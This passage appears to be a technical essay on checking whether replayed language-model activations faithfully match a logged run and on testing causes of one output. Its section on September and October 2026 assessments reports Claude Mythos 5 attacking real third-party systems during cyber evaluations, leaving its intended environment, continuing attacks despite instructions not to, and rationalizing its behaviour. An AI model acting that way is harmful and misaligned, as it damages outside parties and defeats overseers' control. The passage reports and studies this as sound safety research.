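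Cross-entropy is easy to match with the wrong model. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average cross-entropy matched the original's, they could barely tell the two apart with this test. If the log records the top-k and top-p settings, the researcher can also count tokens that those filters should have removed. Such tokens made up 0.04 per cent of Llama's tokens in a correct run and 0.92 per cent with 4-bit weights.

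### Log-probabilities

With log-probabilities logged from the original run, the researcher can compute the gap between the original and replayed values at each token. The mean gap should use absolute values so that positive and negative gaps don't cancel. The researcher should also look at the largest gap, because the mean can hide a large difference at a single token. If 499 tokens have gaps of 0.01 and one has a gap of 1.0, the mean is only 0.012.

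The position of the gaps helps identify the cause. A wrong token cannot affect anything before it, so if the gaps are small up to position 300 and large from there on, the transcript probably went wrong around there. Large gaps from the first output token suggest a problem with the prompt. One large gap among small ones is more likely to come from rounding or from routing to different experts.

An operator can make the same test more informative by logging several candidate tokens per position. LOGIC, a method described by Karvonen and colleagues, records the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens at selected positions. Two runs could give "I" the same probability but give "To" different probabilities, and a log of only the chosen token would not show the difference.

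### Using the seed

If the log includes the seed and the engine's sampling method is known, a replay can regenerate the random values that the server added to the logits in Gumbel-max sampling. Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", then measures how far the logged token $t^*$ was from winning:

$$m = \min\Big(\max_i\,(\ell_i + T z_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T z_{t^*}),\; \Delta_{\max}\Big).$$

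Here $\ell_i$ is the replay's logit for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $z_i$ is the Gumbel value from the seed. The margin $m$ is zero if the replay would have picked the same token as the original run. The cap $\Delta_{\max}$ stops a few extreme tokens from dominating the average. A token that the replay's filters exclude is assigned a margin of $\Delta_{\max}$. At temperature zero, $m$ is the difference between the top logit and the logit of the original token.

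Suppose the server had sampled the refusal at a temperature of 0.5. At position 20, the server's logits were 12.004 for "I" and 12.000 for "To", and the replay's differ slightly.

| Token | Logit in the replay | Gumbel value from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 11.98 | 0.92 | 12.44 |
| "To" | 12.02 | 0.90 | 12.47 |
| "Sorry" | 10.50 | 1.80 | 11.40 |

The replay would have picked "To", so the logged "I" has a margin of 12.47 − 12.44 = 0.03. That is about half a bfloat16 step for numbers of this size, so rounding can easily explain it. If the log had contained "Sorry", the margin would have been 1.07. In Karvonen and colleagues' correct runs of Llama on one type of GPU, 99.9 per cent of margins were 0.12 or less, but about one in 10,000 was above 1.9. A single large margin is therefore worth investigating but does not prove an error.

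The study's main figure, a match of over 98 per cent of tokens, does not hold for every setup. Karvonen and colleagues checked all the outputs in this table with vLLM on an H200 GPU.

| How the original run differed from the check | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens that matched | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup | 99% | 99.9% |
| A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 99% | 95% |
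| 8-bit KV cache | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

Most tokens matched even with the wrong seed, because models are often nearly certain of the next token. A check that uses entirely the wrong random numbers can therefore still match 85 per cent of tokens.

Because so many tokens match even when the setup is faulty, detecting a subtle error takes a large sample. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty setup scores worse than a batch from a correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. For 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was 0.53 with one token, 0.71 with ten and 0.999 with 300. An 8-bit KV cache took several thousand tokens to detect reliably. The nine tokens of the refusal are far too few, so the operator would have to test the server's setup on many answers from the same period.

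### Activation fingerprints

A fingerprint is a short summary of an activation, saved by the server during the original run. Comparing fingerprints can reveal differences between the replay and the original even where the tokens match, so this check needs far fewer tokens than comparing the tokens alone.

In Activation-DiFR, the server multiplies an activation $x$, with $D$ numbers, by a random matrix $P$ that reduces it to $k$ numbers. The replay does the same with its own activation $\hat{x}$, using the same matrix, and compares the results:

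$$d = \lVert Px - P\hat{x} \rVert.$$

Random projections roughly preserve distances. If the rows of the projection matrix $P$ are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying the distance $d$ between the projected vectors by $\sqrt{D/k}$ estimates the distance between the full vectors. For $D = 4{,}096$ numbers reduced to $k = 32$, the factor is about 11 and the estimate is typically off by about an eighth. That is accurate enough to tell the usual noise of about 1 per cent from a difference of 10 per cent.

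Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 using two tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took about 16 tokens. The fingerprint covers only the layer it came from, so an operator who expects to study layer 16 needs to save a fingerprint from that layer.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed for checking inference companies. The method keeps the 128 largest entries of the last layer's vector at every 32nd token. Large entries are the most stable, since most of the serious rounding errors occur in entries close to zero. The method stores the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through them, so it doesn't have to store their positions separately. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full vectors.

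The checker runs the whole transcript in one prefill and compares each large entry's exponent and mantissa. A transcript fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissa differences have a mean above 10 steps or a median above 8. Ong and colleagues chose these limits from the errors they measured in correct runs.

| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
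| Same model and prompt; different GPUs, GPU counts or attention kernels | At most 28 |
| Limit | 38 |
| Added instruction to praise tacos in every answer | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC separated all of these cases without error, but Ong and colleagues expect small changes to the prompt or the weights to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC misses quantization when it uses its single set of limits. These limits are also loose for activation analysis. Ten mantissa steps in bfloat16 are 4 to 8 per cent of a number's value, several times the usual noise, so a replay could pass and still be too inaccurate for a delicate measurement.

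### When the GPUs differ

For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, checking outputs from other GPUs or from Transformers made almost no difference to detection. Detection was much harder for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Once Karvonen and colleagues counted both A100 and H200 runs as correct, Token-DiFR could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and its AUC was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. Fingerprints also needed more data when the GPUs differed. To detect an 8-bit KV cache with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s and 7.25 bytes when the original run used A100s, while TOPLOC needed 0.56 and 32 bytes.

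Changing the engine mattered even more for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Outputs from Transformers had an average Token-DiFR margin of 0.06 when checked in vLLM, compared with 0.02 for an 8-bit KV cache and 0.05 for 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the model's mixture-of-experts design or differences between the two implementations caused this. They excluded the Transformers runs from their main set of correct runs because the difference seemed too large to call noise. Researchers who generate text with vLLM and replay it in Transformers should therefore test that combination on their own model first.

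Averaging can also hide rare errors. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that ignored the logits for 1 per cent of tokens and picked one of the top two at random. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin did not reveal the bug across GPU types. When they set all but the most extreme margins to zero before averaging, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

### Setting a limit and making a decision

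To interpret a gap of 0.04, the researcher needs to know how large the gaps are when nothing is wrong. They can measure this noise floor using runs known to be good.

1. Generate a few hundred answers with the serving configuration in the log, saving the tokens and log-probabilities. If the original load is unknown, vary it.
2. Replay them exactly as the transcript in question will be replayed.
3. Record the mean and largest absolute gap for each answer, and set limits that only a few good answers exceed.
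4. Repeat the replays with a deliberate error, such as a missing system prompt, and confirm that they fail.
5. Only then look at the gaps for the transcript itself.

Suppose the researcher does this with 200 answers about as long as the refusal and gets the following made-up results.

| Replays | Mean absolute gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs: value that 2 of 200 exceed | 0.030 | 0.15 |
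| System prompt left out: lowest value | 0.080 | 0.31 |
| The refusal | 0.012 | 0.04 |

The refusal is below both limits, so the researcher accepts the replay. Each limit rejects 1 per cent of good replays, so together they reject at most 2 per cent. But the largest gap is at "I", which had a probability of 48.1 per cent on the server and has 46.2 per cent in the replay. If "To" gained what "I" lost, it now has 49.8 per cent and would have been chosen instead. The replay is good enough for using the probe for violence on the programmer's question, but not for explaining why the model chose "I" over "To", because the researcher should require a replay used for that to preserve the order of the two tokens.

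Limits do not carry over from one setting to another. TOPLOC has separate limits for float32, and text generated in bfloat16 always fails them. Ong and colleagues found that mantissa errors grow moderately over a long answer, as errors in the KV cache build up. The known-good answers should therefore match the transcript in length as well as number format. Adding more kinds of known-good run makes false alarms rarer, but more real errors go undetected, as the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B show.

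A company can set a limit in the same way without seeing any probabilities. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi K2 models, compares other companies' versions with its own on 4,000 requests. It uses an F1 score, which combines the share of a vendor's tool calls that the official version also made with the share of the official version's calls that the vendor also made. According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, repeated runs of the official service scored 84 per cent on average and 82.71 per cent at worst for one K2 model, so the company accepts anything above 80 per cent. The limit has to allow for the differences that random sampling causes between official runs, so real faults can also pass.

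### The controls in *Before the Choice*

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes its checks in more detail than most interpretability studies. It examines whether a model's activations contain information about a path the model is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B-it read descriptions of small networks of paths and chose between actions A and B. Sion saved 62 vectors at the last prompt token for each of 4,800 prompts, and later did the same for a second set of 4,800.

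Each capture included 20 replays, which had to be bitwise identical, and in both sets they were. This shows the setup was repeatable, but 20 replays cannot rule out occasional differences. If each replay were an independent test, a setup that differed 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. Twenty replays would usually expose a less stable setup, such as the one in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), where repeated GPU runs of a fixed model on a fixed input produced the same tokens in only 16 of 20 comparisons.

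Sion also recomputed the logits from the saved vectors, taken before and after the final normalization. The choice between A and B had to stay the same, and no logit in the vocabulary could differ by more than 0.25. The largest differences were between 0.195 and 0.205. This control confirms that the files contain the right vectors from the right side of the normalization. It does not compare two runs of the model, so the 0.25 limit does not measure how far a replay may drift.

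The first capture stopped because a near-tie had switched the most likely first token in the whole vocabulary, although the logits were within the limit and the choice between A and B was unchanged. Sion discarded those activations, changed the program to log near-ties instead of stopping, and ran the capture again. Requiring an exact match on the top token is too strict in bfloat16.

Other controls were checks for NaN and infinity, a fixed version of the weights, and hashes to confirm that the files had not changed. A later experiment tested the causal restriction directly, using pairs of prompts that were identical up to a certain line. The saved vectors before that line had to match bit for bit, and they did in all 1,000 pairs. The first full capture took about ten minutes of GPU time and cost 58 cents.

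### What a pass proves

Matching activations show that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues call this the difference between "reconstructability" and "generation authenticity". A dishonest company could write any text it liked, run it through the right model, save the fingerprints and pass every activation test. Ong and colleagues describe a cheaper fraud, in which a small model writes the answer and the large model only processes it.

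The same thing can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a separate safety filter had detected the word "kill" and inserted a standard refusal. A replay would still give valid activations for the model reading that refusal, and the probe would still show how the model represented the question. But any explanation of why the model refused would be wrong, because the refusal came from the filter.

Testing the tokens can sometimes show that a filter, rather than the model, wrote a message. If the filter's wording were improbable for the model, its log-probabilities in the replay would be low. Token-DiFR is stricter because the text must also be consistent with the random values from the seed. Neither test helps much if the standard refusal is exactly what the model would have written. In that case, the only safeguard is a log of which component produced each message.

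### What the tests could have caught in 2025

Faults occur at several stages between the request and the answer, and no single test covers them all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that affected Claude in August and September 2025. The first sent requests to servers set up for longer texts, and affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. The second gave unsuitable tokens a high probability, which produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters mentioned earlier. The third was a bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which could drop the most likely one.

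Karvonen and colleagues link the stray characters to the dropped tokens, but Anthropic traces the two problems to separate faults. The distinction matters for a replay because the sampling code drops the best token after the model has computed its logits, so the activations are correct and a fingerprint would match. The researcher would then search the activations for the cause of a choice that the sampling code had made. A greedy replay would expose the fault, because the logged token's logit would be further below the top token's than rounding could explain.

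Anthropic's usual evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The dropped-token bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and its behaviour could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Checking each token in real traffic would be a better way to catch such a bug than relying on an average score on a benchmark.

Most of the faults with Kimi K2 were outside the model's computation. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test in which K2 on vLLM produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. vLLM had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also turned empty messages into stray code in the prompt, and its parser rejected some usable tool calls because their labels had an unexpected format. After corrections to the chat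 template, valid calls rose to 1,007.

The table shows which tests would probably have caught each fault, though nobody appears to have tried them all.

| Fault | Activation fingerprint | Token or log-probability test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | Only if those servers computed noticeably different numbers | Same |
| Claude: high probability for unsuitable tokens | Only if the error arose before the saved layer | Yes |
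| Claude: best token dropped | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2: faulty prompt | Yes, if the replay uses the correct prompt | Same |
| Kimi K2: parser rejects usable calls | No | No; compare the raw tokens with the parsed reply |

If the log holds the tokens the server used for the faulty prompt, replaying them will pass the check, as it should, because the model did process that malformed prompt. A replay that rebuilds the prompt with a corrected template would fail, and comparing the two sets of tokens would then show what had gone wrong.

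Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the strange benchmark scores in later complaints about Kimi models to wrong decoding settings, such as the temperature. Activation fingerprints would not reveal a wrong temperature either, because temperature affects only which token comes next.

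## Testing what caused one observed behaviour

Suppose a replay of the refusal passes these checks, and the probe for violence gives a high score at position 20. The score suggests that the model represented the question as a request for help with violence. The model may still have refused for another reason, such as a rule in the system prompt against technical support. Activations hold a lot of information that has no effect on the next word, so finding the cause requires changing something and seeing whether the output changes.

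### Editing an activation during a replay

The most direct test removes the suspected cause and leaves the logged text alone. Let $v$ be the direction the probe reads, scaled to length 1, $x$ the activation after layer 16 at position 20, and $\bar{x}$ the average activation over many ordinary prompts. A hook replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x - \big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot v\big)\, v.$$

This edit, known as mean ablation, sets the vector's component along $v$ to an average value and changes nothing perpendicular to $v$. If $x \cdot v$ is 9 and the average is 2, the edit moves the vector 7 units back along $v$. The later layers then compute with $x'$, and the researcher compares the log-probability of "I" with and without the edit. If the probability fell from 48.1 to 20 per cent, the log-probability would change by −0.88.

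The same pass gives the change at every later token of the refusal, and the sum is the change for the whole answer. Most of it usually comes from the first few tokens, because after "I can't help with" the word "that" is nearly certain with or without the edit. Editing only position 20 may understate the effect, because later tokens can still attend to the position of "kill", where the representation of violence is intact. The test is therefore worth repeating with the edit at every position of the question.

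Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use this kind of edit to search for causes among about two million features of a sparse autoencoder. A separate forward pass for each feature would cost too much, so they estimate the rise in log-loss (the negative log-probability) from its gradient $g$:

$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big),$$

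where $d$ is the feature's direction, $a$ the activation and $\bar{a}$ its average. With a gradient of −0.1 along $v$ and an excess of 7, the estimate for the refusal would be 0.7, somewhat below the 0.88 in the example. The estimate is good only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the original and the edited activation. They recommend using completions that the model itself sampled, because the score is meant to estimate what did cause a completion. That is another reason to replay the logged tokens and not a similar answer.

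Activation patching replaces part of an activation with values from another input, called the donor. The donor could be the same question with "stop" in place of "kill", if both versions have the same number of tokens. The size of the change matters as well as its content. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested patches on 304 inputs where a model had to choose between "is" and "are". Their reference patch made the donor's answer outrank the original one on 175 inputs. An alternative patch for the same features, scaled to the same length, failed to reverse the ranking on 11 of those inputs and reversed it on one other. When they instead scaled the alternative patch to change the output distribution by the same amount, it matched the reference patch's result on all 304 inputs. A conclusion about what caused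 one refusal could also depend on how the patch is scaled, so the researcher should report results at several strengths.

### Letting the model continue

A lower probability for "I" doesn't necessarily mean the model would have helped, since "I" can also begin a helpful reply such as "I can explain how". To find out what the model would have written, the researcher keeps the edit in place and lets it generate from position 20.

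| Test | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an activation and score the logged tokens | Did this part of the activation make the logged words more probable? | What the model would have written instead |
| Edit an activation and generate a new continuation | What does the model write with the edit in place? | Whether one changed answer is due to the edit or to sampling |

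Dupre la Tour and Mossing rank features by how much they favoured misaligned answers over acceptable ones to the same prompts, using 35 pairs of answers in one case study and 148 in another. They then steer the model with each of the top 100 features and have another model grade the new answers. The same feature, associated with provocative language, ranked first in both studies. Steering with it raised misaligned answers by 53 per cent and undue agreement with users by 40 per cent. For comparison, they also plot the typical effect of randomly chosen features.

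### The baseline and the noise floor

To measure the effect of an edit, the edited run should be compared with an unedited run in the same serving configuration. The server's log-probability for "I" was −0.73. If replays in Transformers give −0.78 without the edit and −0.79 with it, the edit changed the log-probability by only −0.01. Comparing the edited replay with the server's value would give −0.06, which includes the −0.05 difference between the server and the unedited replay.

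The unedited run should use the same hook as the edited run and write back the vector it read, because a hook can add a rounding step. Both runs should have the same batch and sequence length. Prefix caching should be off, or the engine might skip the edited positions and reuse keys and values from an unedited run.

Now suppose the unedited run gives −0.73 and the edited one −0.76, a change of −0.03. The researcher has also measured a noise floor of 0.05, the largest difference between unedited replays at different batch sizes. If noise can move the comparison by that much in either direction, the effect of the edit could be anything from −0.08 to +0.02. The result shows neither that the representation of violence favoured the refusal nor that it had no effect.

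A deterministic engine would give exactly −0.03 every time, but that would not make the number meaningful. Any edit changes the rounding in every later step, and in the Unimatch experiments a single rounding step was enough to cause most of the usual difference between two engines. Researchers using a deterministic setup should therefore measure the noise floor with tiny, meaningless edits, because the difference between identical runs would always be zero.

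Averaging can reveal a small effect. If the researcher runs 25 matched pairs, each under a different configuration, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.025, the standard error of their average is 0.005. An average difference of −0.03 would then be clear evidence of an effect across configurations, rather than in the logged run specifically.

The near-tie at position 20 also means that almost any edit could turn the refusal into a helpful answer under greedy decoding. Removing $v$ should therefore be compared with edits of the same length in random directions. If the random edits leave the probability of "I" between 44 and 52 per cent, while removing $v$ lowers it to 20 per cent, the representation of violence did favour the refusal. It would still be only part of the explanation, because a different batch size might also have produced a helpful answer with the representation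 in place.

### Giving both continuations the same random draws

Sampling makes a single pair of continuations hard to interpret. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and an edit lowers the probability of "I" from 60 to 45 per cent. With independent random draws, an edited and an unedited run choose different tokens 51 per cent of the time, but two unedited runs also differ 48 per cent of the time. A single pair therefore gives almost no evidence of the edit's effect.

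Reusing the Gumbel values removes most of this variation. With the same values in both runs, only a change in the logits can change the choice. The two runs now differ 15 per cent of the time, and without an edit they differ only because of rounding. If the log includes the seed and the engine assigns its random numbers in the same way, the researcher can use the draws from the original run.

Without the seed, researchers have to infer the random draws from the observed text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2025) samples Gumbel values consistent with that text, then uses them to generate text from the edited model. In the two-token case, if the original run chose "I", the edited run also chooses it with probability 0.45/0.60, or 75 per cent. The paper applies this method to common ways of editing models and finds that they cause considerable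 unintended changes to the text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the random values but changes earlier words instead of the model.

Both methods assume that the edit does not affect the random values and that the tokens came from Gumbel-max sampling. Other samplers can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. For example, one common sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number.

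| | "To" | "I" | "Sorry" | Token chosen by a draw of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 | "I" |
| After the edit | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | "Sorry" |

The edit made "I" more probable, but the sampled token changed from "I" to "Sorry". Gumbel-max sampling would have kept "I", because its logit did not fall relative to that of "Sorry". Oberst and Sontag (2019) call this property counterfactual stability in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. The property is guaranteed if the server uses Gumbel-max sampling, but for any other sampler, or an unknown one, it is an assumption that can't be tested from the logged text.

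Pairing is most useful up to the first changed token. After that, the same random values apply to different sentences, and a later difference may have little to do with the edit.

### One refusal or a refusal rate

So far, the claim has been that the representation of violence contributed to this one refusal. A researcher may instead want to know how often the model refuses the question and whether the representation raises that rate. This requires generating many new answers with different seeds. If the model refuses in 80 of 200 unedited runs and 20 of 200 edited ones, the rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

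Such an experiment doesn't need to reproduce any answer exactly, because rounding adds only a little to the variation already measured across samples. The weights, prompt, sampling settings and number format still have to match those of the system under study.

A rate can't replace analysis of the event, though. The model might refuse 40 per cent of the time mainly because it misreads "kill", while this particular refusal began when rounding broke a near-tie. A perfect replay of one refusal also doesn't show how often to expect others.

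### Anthropic's September 2026 assessment

Anthropic used both kinds of evidence in its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models acted against real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The assessment analyses three of the incidents in depth. In July, the company had written that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were part of a simulation, but it later judged that this conclusion relied too heavily on what the models had written about themselves.

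It did use activations, with two tools. The first was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards a close match between the original and reconstructed activations. The second, the template lens, scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

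The methods section does not specify whether the activations came from live capture or a replay. Since Anthropic found these incidents by searching saved transcripts, a replay seems more likely.

During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the NLA descriptions suggested that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. With the template lens, words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that treated the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control. Anthropic called this evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. NLAs can invent details, and these measurements do not show that the apparent doubt influenced any action.

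Anthropic also applied NLAs to answers the model gave when researchers cut the transcript short and inserted a question. About 4 per cent of 2,430 answers showed stable signs of rationalization. The activations came from newly generated answers, so they are weaker evidence about the original run than activations from the logged text.

Researchers in this assessment tested causes by editing text rather than activations. They changed the transcript at a chosen point, sampled new continuations and had a language model grade them. At one point in the Mythos 5 transcript, signs that the environment was real raised the share of continuations acknowledging this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share that went outside the intended environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real reduced the rate of the planned harmful action to zero,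 and 22 per cent of those continuations still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly.

In another incident, an internal research model stopped after recognising a real company's name. Anthropic resampled from that point, for up to ten actions at a time.

| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which the model stopped |
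|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral sentence at the start of the reasoning | 14% |
| Sentence saying the environment is real | 100% |
| Sentence saying it is simulated | 0% |

The baseline matters in text experiments too. Inserting a sentence may itself have raised the rate, so the other inserted sentences should be compared with the neutral sentence's 14 per cent rather than with 5.5 per cent.

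Anthropic described the original stop as possibly a lucky outcome. This describes how often the model stops, so it is compatible with the explanation that the model stopped because it recognised the name. Anthropic also acknowledges that the rate over a longer run is uncertain. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of ending the attack, the chance of a stop would reach about one half after 120 actions, but if the decisions were strongly correlated, the model might never stop.

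### The October 2026 assessments

A separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) led to two reports in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 original runs. AISI's account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), examines the most serious run by resampling text, with full access to the models' written reasoning.

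They had the transcript condensed into a summary just before a key action, added evidence that the target was a real person, and let the model resume from there with simulated tools, rather than from the exact logged context. This is a regeneration from a new prompt, so the right baseline is the unedited summary, not the original run. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 samples (12 per cent), though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 31 per cent.

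Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour was inconsistent with its answers to direct questions, and that the evidence supports motivated reasoning as an explanation. They did not investigate whether differences in how its alignment training generalised caused the inconsistency. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

Models are also harder to compare if they recognise the test. Newer Claude models behaved better in both investigations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. More samples from the same simulation would make the rates more precise but would not distinguish between these explanations.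 Activations might help, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs revealed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. To find out whether such recognition caused the caution, someone would still have to edit its representation in the activations and measure the behaviour again.

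## How often published findings rest on reruns

Suppose the researcher publishes the finding about the word "kill" and describes the activations only as coming from "the refusal". Readers can't tell whether they were recorded in the run that produced that refusal, in a replay of it, or in a run that generated another refusal a week later.

No published audit appears to have counted how many interpretability findings depend on a second run, so the field has no reliable rate. The best available hint comes from the developers of vLLM-Lens at the UK AI Security Institute, who call generating text with vLLM and then switching to Transformers a common earlier workflow. They give no figure, and they made the remark while explaining why researchers needed their tool. They complain that the workflow is slow and inflexible, but do not discuss whether the activations from Transformers match the text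 generated with vLLM. They also do not say whether researchers usually pass on the token IDs or only the text.

### What related audits have counted

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) is the largest survey of a related question, which concerns the software that runs the models. The researchers collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2023 to 2025. With a language model's help, they identified 9,018 papers whose authors had run an open model themselves. They then looked for code that would reveal the software or, failing that, for the software's name in the text.

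| What the paper provides | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A code repository with a list of required software | 3,860 | 43% |
| A code repository without such a list | 1,778 | 20% |
| A link to another kind of site, which the survey did not inspect | 663 | 7% |
| No usable code, but the engine's name | 1,000 | 11% |
| No usable code and no engine name | 1,717 | 19% |

These papers come from all of machine learning, and few of them study activations. A list of required software is also limited evidence of how an activation study was run. Installing vLLM installs Transformers too, so a list that names both doesn't show whether the researchers used both, or which program generated the text and which supplied the activations.

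Smaller audits examine other omissions. *Position* (2026) examined whether ten mechanistic interpretability papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored how fully papers describe their tests. It gave the paper behind SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, half marks for inference settings. That paper reports greedy decoding and one attempt per task but does not name the engine that ran its open model.

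An audit based only on reading papers can miss checks that researchers ran but didn't report, a limitation that *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) acknowledges in its own audit of five interpretability papers. Running the code would settle more questions, but *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by executing it, found that failures were common. Causes included missing packages and trouble with the internals of transformer models.

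### Eight studies and the source of their activations

Without an audit, a handful of studies can at least show which designs exist. This convenience sample contains eight studies that analyse language model activations. They were chosen to cover different designs, so the counts describe only these eight.

Two of them are about training probes for safety monitoring. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. In *PRISM* (2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues trained a model to read another model's activations and list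 the instructions they represent. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) studies how messages between models affect their choices in strategic games. Earlier sections describe the other four.

| Study | Text the model processed | Source of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Prompts | A pass over fixed text |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Texts by GPT-4o and from existing datasets | A pass over fixed text |
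| Chen and colleagues | 500 general-text prompts | A pass over fixed text |
| Sion | Descriptions of networks of paths | A pass over fixed text, with 20 replays as a check |
| Gressel and colleagues | The model's own answers | Live capture, by the paper's definition; replay in two control experiments |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Sampled completions | Replay, because the method needs gradients, which engines do not compute while generating |
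| *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* | Games between models | Apparently regeneration, in a second program |
| Anthropic's September 2026 assessment | Transcripts of incidents, and new answers to inserted questions | Not stated for the transcripts; regeneration for the answers |

Half of the studies in the sample used fixed text, so there was no original answer for the activations to match. Of the four studies of models' own output, one defines its activations as those recorded during generation, one had to replay the output, one apparently generated new conversations, and one does not make clear where its main activations came from.

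The details of the second run are often hard to find. *PRISM* and the high-stakes study don't name an engine or a number format in their main texts, and Kramár and colleagues don't name either in their section on collecting activations. The first two papers have public code that may include these details.

*PRISM* also shows that a careful paper can leave its design unclear. Gressel and colleagues define their data as activations "recorded during generation". In their control experiments, they kept each answer fixed and extracted the activations again under altered conditions, for example with attention to the prompt blocked. They compared the results with a "full extraction context" baseline, whose scores are identical to the main results on all four test sets. Either the researchers compared live activations with replayed ones, or the main activations also came from a pass over the finished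 answer. The distinction matters little here, because blocking attention to the prompt cut the share of instructions recovered from 77 to 54 per cent, far more than rounding could. If the effect were smaller, a reader would need to know which method was used.

The game study discloses that it used different programs for the games and the activations. The models played in Ollama, which runs models locally, at a temperature of 0.8 and without a seed, so nobody could regenerate those games exactly. For the activations, the researchers converted the same compressed weights to float16 and ran them in a second program with fixed seeds. The conversion keeps the rounded weights but changes the arithmetic, which mattered a good deal in Patodiya's agent experiments. The second program also had a context of 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192 and cut messages off at 64 tokens. These two limits would matter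 only for long games or messages, and the prompt asked for messages of at most 20 tokens.

This design suits the question. The study also ran its interventions in the second program, which allowed edited and unedited play to be compared there under the same conditions. The activations can't show why a particular game in Ollama went the way it did.

The probe studies avoid the problem for now because they classify text that already exists. McKenzie and colleagues assume that a deployed monitor will reuse the activations the model computes while answering, so their probes would be trained in one setup and used in another. Kramár and colleagues monitor only prompts but call monitoring outputs an important next step. Developers who train probes on a model's own answers will have to choose between live capture, replay and regeneration.

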